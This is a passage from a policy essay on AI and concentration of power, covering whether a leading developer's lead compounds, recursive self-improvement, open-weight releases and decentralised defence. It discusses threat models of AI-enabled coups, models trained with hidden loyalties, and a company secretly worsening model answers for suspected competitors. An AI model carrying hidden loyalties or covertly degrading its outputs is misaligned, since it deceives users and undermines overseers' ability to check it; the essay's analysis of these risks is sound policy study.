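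The estimate of 90% to 99% has little evidence behind it. No one has ever held secure and unlimited power, so the essay relies on general psychology and history, and it presents its predictions as uncertain. The author's knowledge of Russian serfdom, one of the main historical examples, comes entirely from asking AI models. The essay also accepts that people who win struggles for power may be worse than average. Even if its figures were right, a chance of up to 10% of a permanent and terrible tyranny would be an enormous risk.

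Kind rule by one person would still be a concentration of power. Everyone else might be healthy and rich, but they could not remove the ruler if he stopped being kind. In the essay, such rule is only the least bad practical option, and a slowdown or pause would be better if the world could achieve one.

### Restrictions that reduce control and restrictions that move it

None of this yet shows that governments should restrict AI. If the danger is that a few people control very capable AI, a restriction helps only if it reduces what they can do with it or gives others some control. Moving the same AI from three companies to one ministry would therefore not help.

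A verified worldwide halt could help if it began before AI could replace soldiers and officials, because no company or government would then have AI capable of replacing them. It would do less to limit surveillance. If Pope was right about GPT-4, today's models are already good enough to read everyone's messages, and the hardwired pause would let factories keep making chips that run them more cheaply.

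A single government project is the clearest example of a restriction that moves control of AI. Forethought argues that such a project would make a coup more likely because nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its models, it would have less reason to share its best AI without competitors, and one flaw or hidden loyalty would affect every department that used it. Forethought grants that the project might also reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft. These benefits matter most to people who fear losing control of AI. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable gains much less from them but faces the same risk of a coup, and so has a particularly strong reason to oppose centralisation.

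Smaller measures can also shift power. Hadshar told Qureshi that auditing models for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but might also weaken companies as a check on an abusive government. Government oversight of AI companies has the opposite effect. She sees no reliable answer to which side to trust more. When people imagine choosing between the United States government and Google as dictator of the world, some pick the government because it is more representative and faces stronger checks, while others pick Google because they expect it to be more competent.

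Pope gave the example of a panel that must approve every new use of AI. It could veto any application it disliked, so political groups would fight to control it. It would also have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved AI alignment, because its authority would depend on the problem remaining unsolved. He compared this to giving a government the power, in the early days of computer networks, to stop any computer from communicating with any other. That power would have become a means of mass censorship once everyone used the internet, though it might have seemed minor and technical at first. He preferred a panel that could rule only on narrowly defined safety concerns, using measurements as objective as possible.

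The same test applies to the people who enforce a treaty. If they also had to stop training AI, they would gain the power to inspect and punish, but not an AI workforce that let them ignore the rest of the world. If they could keep developing AI while others stopped, perhaps to catch cheats or study safety, they would become the few people who control it, and might then be able to rule without others' cooperation.

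## Whether the leading developer's advantage grows or shrinks

Anyone who wanted to use AI to rule without others' cooperation would need a large advantage over everyone else who has AI. Rival developers limit that advantage as long as they stay within a few months of one another. If one developer pulls far ahead, leaving AI unrestricted looks much more dangerous. People who agree that AI will be controllable can therefore disagree about policy just because some expect the lead to grow and others expect it to shrink.

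Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, worries about both AI takeover and totalitarian government. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed "polytheistic" AI, a future in which every country, and possibly every company and individual, has its own powerful AI, so that nobody can take over the world. He thought ordinary political theory would clearly favour this over a single AI in charge, but he feared it would be unstable because one AI could easily get ahead of the rest.

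### Three patterns of growth

Buterin argues that whether the leading developer's advantage grows depends on how fast AI improves as it becomes more capable. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a large one.

Let x stand for a developer's level of capability, and suppose that one developer starts at 1 and another at 1.2. Three simple rules give three different outcomes:

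- Under dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential and x(t) = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting level. Both developers multiply their capability by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.2.
- Under dx/dt = x², each gain speeds up the next by more than in proportion, and x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t).
- Under dx/dt = √x, returns diminish and x(t) = (√x₀ + t/2)².

The table uses k = 1 for the exponential case.

| Rule | Levels at t = 0.5 | Levels at t = 0.75 | Ratio at t = 0.75 | Follower's delay |
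|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 1.56 and 1.81 | 1.89 and 2.16 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| dx/dt = x | 1.65 and 1.98 | 2.12 and 2.54 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| dx/dt = x² | 2 and 3 | 4 and 12 | 3.00 | 0.17 |

With diminishing returns, the leader's percentage lead shrinks, although the absolute gap still grows slightly. Under the squared rule, a 20% lead grows into a threefold lead.

The follower's delay stays constant under all three rules because both developers move along the same curve and the leader started further along it. Under the squared rule, the follower reaches each level 0.17 units of time after the leader. Someone who measured only the delay would miss that the leader's relative advantage more than doubled.

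The squared rule soon stops describing anything real, because a developer that starts at 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves a family of such equations. A lead can compound even if no developer ever reaches infinity, as long as the more capable developer also has a higher percentage growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example dx/dt = x log x, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Under that rule, the ratio between developers starting at 2 and 2.4 would grow from 1.2 to about 1.6 at t = 1 and 3.8 at t = 2.

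*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also emphasises the generation time, which is how long it takes to use one AI to produce a better one. Growth can approach infinity only if that time keeps shrinking towards zero. In practice, faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. But by then, a rival a few months behind might be far less capable.

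Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump in which somebody discovers nanotechnology, a way to multiply computing power by 100, or a much better algorithm. They could use it immediately and then find the other possible improvements before anyone else.

### What the equations leave out

The squared rule probably exaggerates how quickly a lead would grow, because these equations leave out the ways followers benefit from the leader's work. Followers read published research, hire the leader's staff and train their models on the leader's answers. A spy who stole the leader's weights could close the gap in a day, and theft becomes more tempting as the lead becomes more valuable.

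The supply of chips could shrink or widen the leading developer's advantage. The leader would slow down if it couldn't get enough chips, however capable its AI was. But if it earned more than its rivals, it could buy more chips and extend its lead, even if better AI did nothing to speed up research.

Followers can also use the leader's AI if the leader sells access to its best model. If research speed depends on the AI that does the research, a follower's growth then depends on the leader's capability as well as its own. If the follower's growth rule becomes dx/dt = x multiplied by the leader's level, it reaches 10 instead of 4 by the time the leader reaches 12, and the ratio stays at 1.2. This assumes that the follower can afford to use the model as heavily as the leader does, which a small company could not. Still, a leader could do a lot to keep rivals close by selling access to its best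 models, or to widen the gap by keeping them in-house.

### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 table, the top-scoring company changed at least six times in eight months. The lead passed from OpenAI to xAI in July 2025, back to OpenAI in August, to Google in November, to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March.

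Some of these changes mean little by themselves. In July, xAI's Grok 4 beat OpenAI's o3 by less than 0.2 points, though each score is uncertain by several points. But a ranking this unstable is good evidence that no company had a commanding lead among publicly available models.

Epoch also measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which shows how quickly advanced AI reaches people whom no company can cut off. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. On average, open models were four months behind by this rule, and six months behind by a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score outright.

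The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

Epoch AI had previously estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The difference in score has also grown slightly, from about 7 points to 8. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the newer estimate covers only five months and its 90% confidence interval runs from 7 to 11 points. It is also unclear how large a difference in real ability 8 points represents, because an index can rank models and date their progress but can't show whether one is 20% more capable than another or three times as capable. Buterin's argument is about that ratio.

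Government testers have compared models on hacking, which matters more than most skills for seizing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber attacks and defence at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

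More recent results are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In September, open models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. These figures suggest that the four-month average is too low for some important skills, but they don't show that the lag has grown since AISI's measurement, because the tests differ.

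A developer can also be only a few months behind the leader and still have a much less capable model if the leader has just made a big advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal project using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, found that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model already scored 60.

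### Models that companies keep back

Public comparisons probably understate the lead, for two reasons that Epoch AI gives. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, whether for safety, for profit or to keep them from competitors. Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, without a score.

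Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release. The company's capability lead over open models is then seven months, although public release dates show only four. Between two closed developers, release dates could understate or overstate the lead, since the follower may also have an unreleased model.

The measurements also come from a period when leaders mostly released their models. Followers could study them, use them for research and train on their answers. If leaders decided that their best models were too dangerous or too valuable to sell access to, followers would lose that help and the lag would probably grow. The small gaps recorded so far are therefore weaker evidence about that scenario.

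### AI that does AI research

The main reason to expect a lead to compound is that AI has started to speed up AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this trend continues far enough, it could produce an AI that designs and builds its successor without human help, known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not consider it inevitable.

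Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gather the companies' own measurements:

- The code that Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Claude models from 2025 won half the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.
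- Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code and OpenAI's figure measure how much the companies use AI, and only indirectly how much it speeds up research. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a broader survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The trend is clear but its size is uncertain, and the companies that publish these figures have a commercial interest in impressive ones.

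Even a real fourfold gain might not widen the leader's advantage. If the leading developers all have similar AI, they speed up together. And if each further improvement is harder to find, the extra speed may only keep progress at its old rate.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if a developer stopped adding people and computing power, and only its AI kept improving. Progress would accelerate if the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rose, and gradually slow to a halt if it fell. The same condition separates a growing lead from a shrinking one in the simple equations, so their estimate bears directly on Buterin's argument.

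They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.
- The remaining quantity is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it properly.

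The product is greater than 1 if the last quantity exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To see how close the world is to that threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. A twofold gain, the top of the range in the broader survey, would mean about 4% a point.

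This average could hide a recent change. If the first 8 points raised productivity by only 20%, the next 8 must have more than tripled it to produce a fourfold gain overall. That is about 16% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

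Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points more towards acceleration. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would make the return to research greater than 1. This is consistent with the 9% figure, because Forethought considers a future in which AI does the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps people now. Feedback that is too weak to cause acceleration today can become strong enough once AI takes over more of the work.

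Outsiders might not notice when AI improvements start to compound. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid without compounding. Counting new models or plotting their scores therefore won't show whether improvements are compounding. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, because those figures would be much more informative.

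Forecasts also vary. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, because an AI could build its own successor without effective compute growing three times as fast if chips held progress back.

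### Limits that would let rivals catch up

AI may speed up only part of AI R&D. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that AI agents may do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because each attempt is cheap to test. Pretraining is harder for them to improve, because testing whether a change works at scale requires a long, expensive run.

If two necessary processes each account for half the computation a model requires, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the total falls by at most half. The leading developer progresses quickly and then stalls. A rival that makes the same improvement six months later reaches the same limit, and the gap closes unless the leader's AI has meanwhile learned to improve the other process.

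Developers may also need more chips to benefit from better algorithms. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. A company whose AI produced excellent new algorithms would then have to wait for hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether the need for compute to run experiments would also hold back AI researchers, but the data on how easily labour can replace compute are inconclusive.

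If chips do limit progress, the companies that own them have more power. A few large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and AI developers rent much of what they use. A developer whose AI pulled far ahead might still depend on a cloud company that also serves its rivals or builds rival models itself. This dependence would slow the developer but strengthen the cloud companies. It would do much less to slow Google if Google took the lead, because Google builds models and also owns computing capacity.

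The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a developer must more than triple its supply every year to keep its share. Its revenue typically doesn't cover this, and outside investors provide most of the money. A lead in capability can therefore turn into a lead in chips as soon as investors expect it to last, though investors can also finance a company that is behind. Local opposition to data centres led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. This opposition probably hurts newcomers most, since the leaders already have data centres.

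Catching up also takes less compute than staying ahead. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A follower who learned which experiments had worked could skip many of the failures. The follower's advantage depends on information leaking out, and a leader that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people who could leave and take its methods with them.

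### Why the same delay could matter more

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Amodei, who expects that with AI improving AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This could happen even if the leader's lead, measured in months, did not grow.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI able to take over AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. If one developer got such AI four months before its nearest rival and did not share it, then at the median speed it would make 32 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the rival could start to accelerate. The low end of the range gives 8 months' worth, and the high end more than ten years' worth.

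OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 32 months later, and it scored about 27 points higher on the ECI. The new gap in the example might be smaller than 27 points, because developers also had far more chips by the end of that period and the example speeds up only software. But it would still be much larger than any gap Epoch has measured between leading companies. The rival would still get the same AI four months after the leader, so a regulator who watched only the delay might conclude that competition was working.

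The leader would have to use its advantage within those months, before its rival had similar AI. Courts and legislatures rarely move that fast. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, but only if it applied to the leader alone.

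## Open models and decentralised defence as safeguards

Courts and legislatures may be too slow to restrain a developer that pulls ahead, but other people with good AI of their own might be able to. Opponents of restrictions usually rely on this possibility. They would publish the weights of powerful models so that anyone can use them without permission, and make society harder to attack so that it matters less who has dangerous AI. Neither safeguard needs a licensing office or a global inspectorate, so both avoid the danger Belrose warned about. It is less clear how well they would restrain a company or government that already has the best AI and most of the chips.

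### Howard's argument for openness

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argued as follows:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to any use, as they can a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it is harmless.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service, such as a chatbot.
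3. Those who still have the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build better ones. Their advantage over everyone else grows as AI becomes more powerful.
4. Anyone who wants to compete with them, or to do harm, will try to get a full model too. They can train one, steal one, or work their way into a company or ministry that has one.
5. The technology ends up with people who are rich, unscrupulous or good at winning power. The public has only the restricted service and can't protect itself.

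Howard thought the groups with full models could become more powerful than any state. He also thought the licensing board might be the most powerful body in the world, because it would decide who could build the technology.

He wanted everyone to have the full model instead. He reasoned that most people aren't malicious and that many would use AI to protect others. Experts on computer security and biological weapons could look for threats with the best tools available and publish what they found. The law would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it. Users who caused harm would be liable, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an audit first.

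Howard argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But a developer's own staff can use a model long before any customer does, so a law about use would have to cover use inside the company. He also thought there was plenty of time to learn from experience, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That estimate is hard to rely on now that companies delegate a growing share of AI research to AI.

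### Barak and Konwinski

Two computer scientists defended broad access again in July 2026, and both conceded more to the other side than Howard had.

Boaz Barak, of Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He compares today's AI to the large IBM computers of the 1960s, which many on the left saw as part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists who wanted to use computers to liberate people built small, cheap machines that led to the personal computer.

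Barak admits that AI is becoming more centralised. It improves with more computing power, data and electricity, so it is moving into ever larger data centres, and the few who can afford those might capture all the value. He worries that concentration of power could be the "default path", but he thinks people can still choose to give up some efficiency and safety for freedom. He points out that governments have often used threats to justify taking freedoms away, even when the threats were real, as with Soviet spies in the McCarthy period. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future. The essay gives good reasons for spreading out AI's power, but it says little about how to do that while scaling favours the largest data centres.

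Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* offers a more concrete plan. Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, one of the companies that objected to a freeze. As an example of concentrated power, he cites an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

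He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. He distinguishes this from "openness at all costs", because he takes the risk of cyber attacks and biological weapons seriously. A commons could let many independent researchers work on a model without its weights being made public.

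Howard estimated that training GPT-4 cost around $100 million, which he thought thousands of companies and most governments could afford. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, and concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes these limits would push its researchers towards new architectures and safety techniques that the companies overlook.

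Even without matching those budgets, a commons could train people who understand frontier AI and don't work for the companies that sell it. Forethought worried about a single government project partly because nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its models. Someone would have to decide which researchers got the commons' computing power, but they could only refuse access to that computing power, whereas a licensing board could forbid the work altogether.

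### What a release gives away

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives other people a great deal, but it keeps several advantages.

| | What other people gain | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use | They can run the model, and nobody can cut them off | Far more chips, so it can run many more copies |
| Alteration | They can retrain the model for their own language, trade or data | Usually the original data and training methods |
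| Inspection | They can study the parameters and look for flaws | Any models it has not released |
| The next model | They have something to learn from and build on | The computing power to train it |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with open models. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on a phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

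Open weights also limit what a monopolist can charge. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. This shifts profit and leverage from the developer to customers and the owners of data centres, including Amazon and Microsoft.

Access to a model's weights makes it easier to inspect, but the weights don't reveal everything. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well, which lets others reproduce them. Several developers, including the research institute Ai2, release all three. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source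 requires. Someone checking whether the developer of such a release had trained in a hidden loyalty would have to search billions of weights for it, without seeing the training examples that produced it.

### Who pays for open models

Releasing a model costs its developer revenue, so open models depend on developers having some reason to give them away. Chinese companies currently have the strongest reasons. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, and China owes its position partly to state subsidies. Leading American companies don't release even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would distill them.

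The data on use show how popular open models have become and how little money they bring in:

- Chinese developers produced 73% of the text handled by OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, in the latest week tracked as of 3 December. American developers produced 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).
- On a similar service run by Vercel, open models went from 7% of the text at the end of last year to 71% in September, but they accounted for only about 23% of spending. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reported these figures.

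The Vercel figures imply that customers paid about eight times as much for text from a closed model as for the same amount from an open one. Both services attract developers who like to switch between models, so they aren't typical of the market. Three providers still dominate business use in the United States, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026).

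Some American companies have other reasons to publish models. Amazon released its first open-weight model in late 2026, and Nvidia is expanding its range. An analyst quoted by UA.News says open models may bring these companies cloud and hardware business, but that lasting revenue from the models themselves is uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed at its April launch, then released an open version to regain ground.

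Any of these companies could stop releasing its models. If Meta decided its next model was too valuable to share, or Beijing told Chinese companies not to release theirs abroad, the public would keep the models it already had but fall further behind each month. Users of Chinese models also depend on companies subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Public funding is a possible alternative. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

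### Releases that nobody can undo

Developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits. They thought developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

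Evidence since then supports part of this warning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the Centre for Future Generations, finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. AISI found that open models are only months behind the frontier at hacking.

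These findings show what people could do with open models, but not how much harm has resulted. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that researchers knew strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI in practice. A fair test would count only the harm that open weights add, since attackers can also misuse closed models and find dangerous information elsewhere.

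Howard's own earlier work gives some support to the worry about misuse. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that a "rogue human" using AI is likely to cause great harm long before a rogue AI does. The argument was partly about the people who run AI companies, but it also applies to a terrorist with a downloaded model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of users matters. Suppose 100 million people can use a model, one in a million of them tries to kill on a large scale, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. There would be 100 attempts and a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If only 10,000 people had access and the same share were malicious, the chance would be about 0.01%. But those 10,000 would have the model to themselves, and if they used it to seize power, they could do much more harm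 than one attacker could. Better defences would allow broad access at lower risk. If they cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be about 1%.

*Beyond the Binary* recommends a compromise in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Howard would object that an open model can never offer the same assurance as a closed one, because users can always retrain it. Whoever decides which models pass would also gain some of the power that openness is supposed to disperse.

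Open releases would also weaken a later pause, because anyone who cheated could start from the best open model, and governments couldn't take it back. But openness is compatible with a cap. Open models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so they might reach a fixed limit fairly soon, and everyone could then use AI at the permitted level. The law would have to restrict training above the cap without banning the publication of models below it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

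### Buterin's d/acc

If limiting who has AI is dangerous, another way to reduce misuse is to make attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls his version of this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up technologies that protect people more than those that help attackers. He is interested in defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, for example:

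- Against disease, air filters, wastewater monitoring, portable devices that detect a virus in a single breath, and vaccines with openly published recipes.
- Against hacking and surveillance, software with mathematically proven security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- Against manipulation, prediction markets and Community Notes, in which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.
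- Against physical disruption, solar panels and batteries that make communities less dependent on a central grid.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Widespread air filtering has already slowed the virus, cheap testing devices warn people when it is present, and about 60% of people follow advice to wear a mask or stay at home. The outbreak disappears in two months without any government having to order people indoors.

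The arithmetic of epidemics makes this plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filtering cuts that to two. If 60% of people follow the advice and each of them infects 90% fewer people, the average falls to 2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.92. That is below one, so the outbreak shrinks even though 40% of people don't follow the advice. With filtering alone the average would be 2, and with the advice alone it would be 1.84, so the virus would keep spreading in either case.

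Buterin also favours defence on political grounds, because he thinks democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, as in Switzerland. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rule, or they accept a protector who never gives up power. An effective defence against engineered viruses would therefore save lives and also weaken the case for a surveillance state to prevent them.

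He explains what goes wrong if any part of the idea is missing. Spreading AI widely while neglecting defence leaves the world open to catastrophe or to a permanent protector. Central control of defence leaves it exposed to the centre's mistakes, such as the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Slowing technology down gives up its benefits and rewards whoever cheats, although he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far.

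The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that society won't build the defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He responded by supporting more liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it in advance. If liability wasn't enough, he would accept a way to temporarily reduce the world's computing power. So even the creator of d/acc doesn't expect defence to replace restrictions if advanced AI arrives soon.

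### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar policy without assuming that superintelligence is near. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they contrast non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm. They think non-proliferation is brittle because it fails if someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train, leaving a society that relied on it with little other protection. They also compare the danger of many applications sharing one flawed model to that of the computer worms that once spread through Microsoft Windows.

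They sort measures for resilience into four groups. Three of these should help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up knowledge, through research on risks and more technical expertise in government
- preparing for specific harms, with early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

The remaining group includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for competition policy, which a government can revise, but not for open models, which it can't recall once people have downloaded them.

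The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports the case for open models and decentralised defence with two examples from computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws far faster than any person could. Attackers can download these tools freely, but defenders have gained more from them because they have deeper access to their own systems. The American government also tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

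Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks. A terrorist with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so these checks work whether the instructions came from an AI or a textbook.

They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. This is true of running a model that is already public, but much less true of training a frontier model, because the chip supply chain has chokepoints. Their case for resilience is therefore stronger for abilities that open models already have than for those that only the next generation will bring.

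Governments have done little to build resilience because it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses to improve their security, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. A fair assessment must therefore compare the restrictions governments would really adopt with the underfunded and uneven defences they would build.

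### When attackers move faster

An attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, but a hospital has to find money, test new software and train its staff. Suppose a closed model can break into a common type of hospital system, and an open model can do the same four months later. If hospitals need a year to replace the system, anyone with the open model can attack them during the last eight months of that year. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition of this kind. They recall a period in the internet's early history when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

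Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She agrees with supporters of open models that trying to stop the spread of such abilities would be draconian and wouldn't work. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. But she criticises those supporters for ending the argument there, because the danger of misuse remains. She wants society to use the buffer to build defences.

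That plan depends on a period when only a few have the new ability. Defenders can prepare best if the developer tells them about the ability or lets them use the model early, and somebody chooses which defenders get that access. If the period of unequal access is short and does end, it might be justified by making hospitals secure.

Decentralised defence also protects people from outsiders better than from their own rulers. Encryption makes mass surveillance harder, and secure software could stop a plotter from hacking an army's weapons, but neither helps if the army's robots openly obey a president who ignores the courts. Buterin himself thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety laws. None of these technologies restores workers' bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

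### Verdon and the hardware objection

Supporters of faster progress have their own criticism of d/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to advance technology as quickly as possible. He and Buterin debated the two philosophies in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which the venture-capital firm a16z reposted in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

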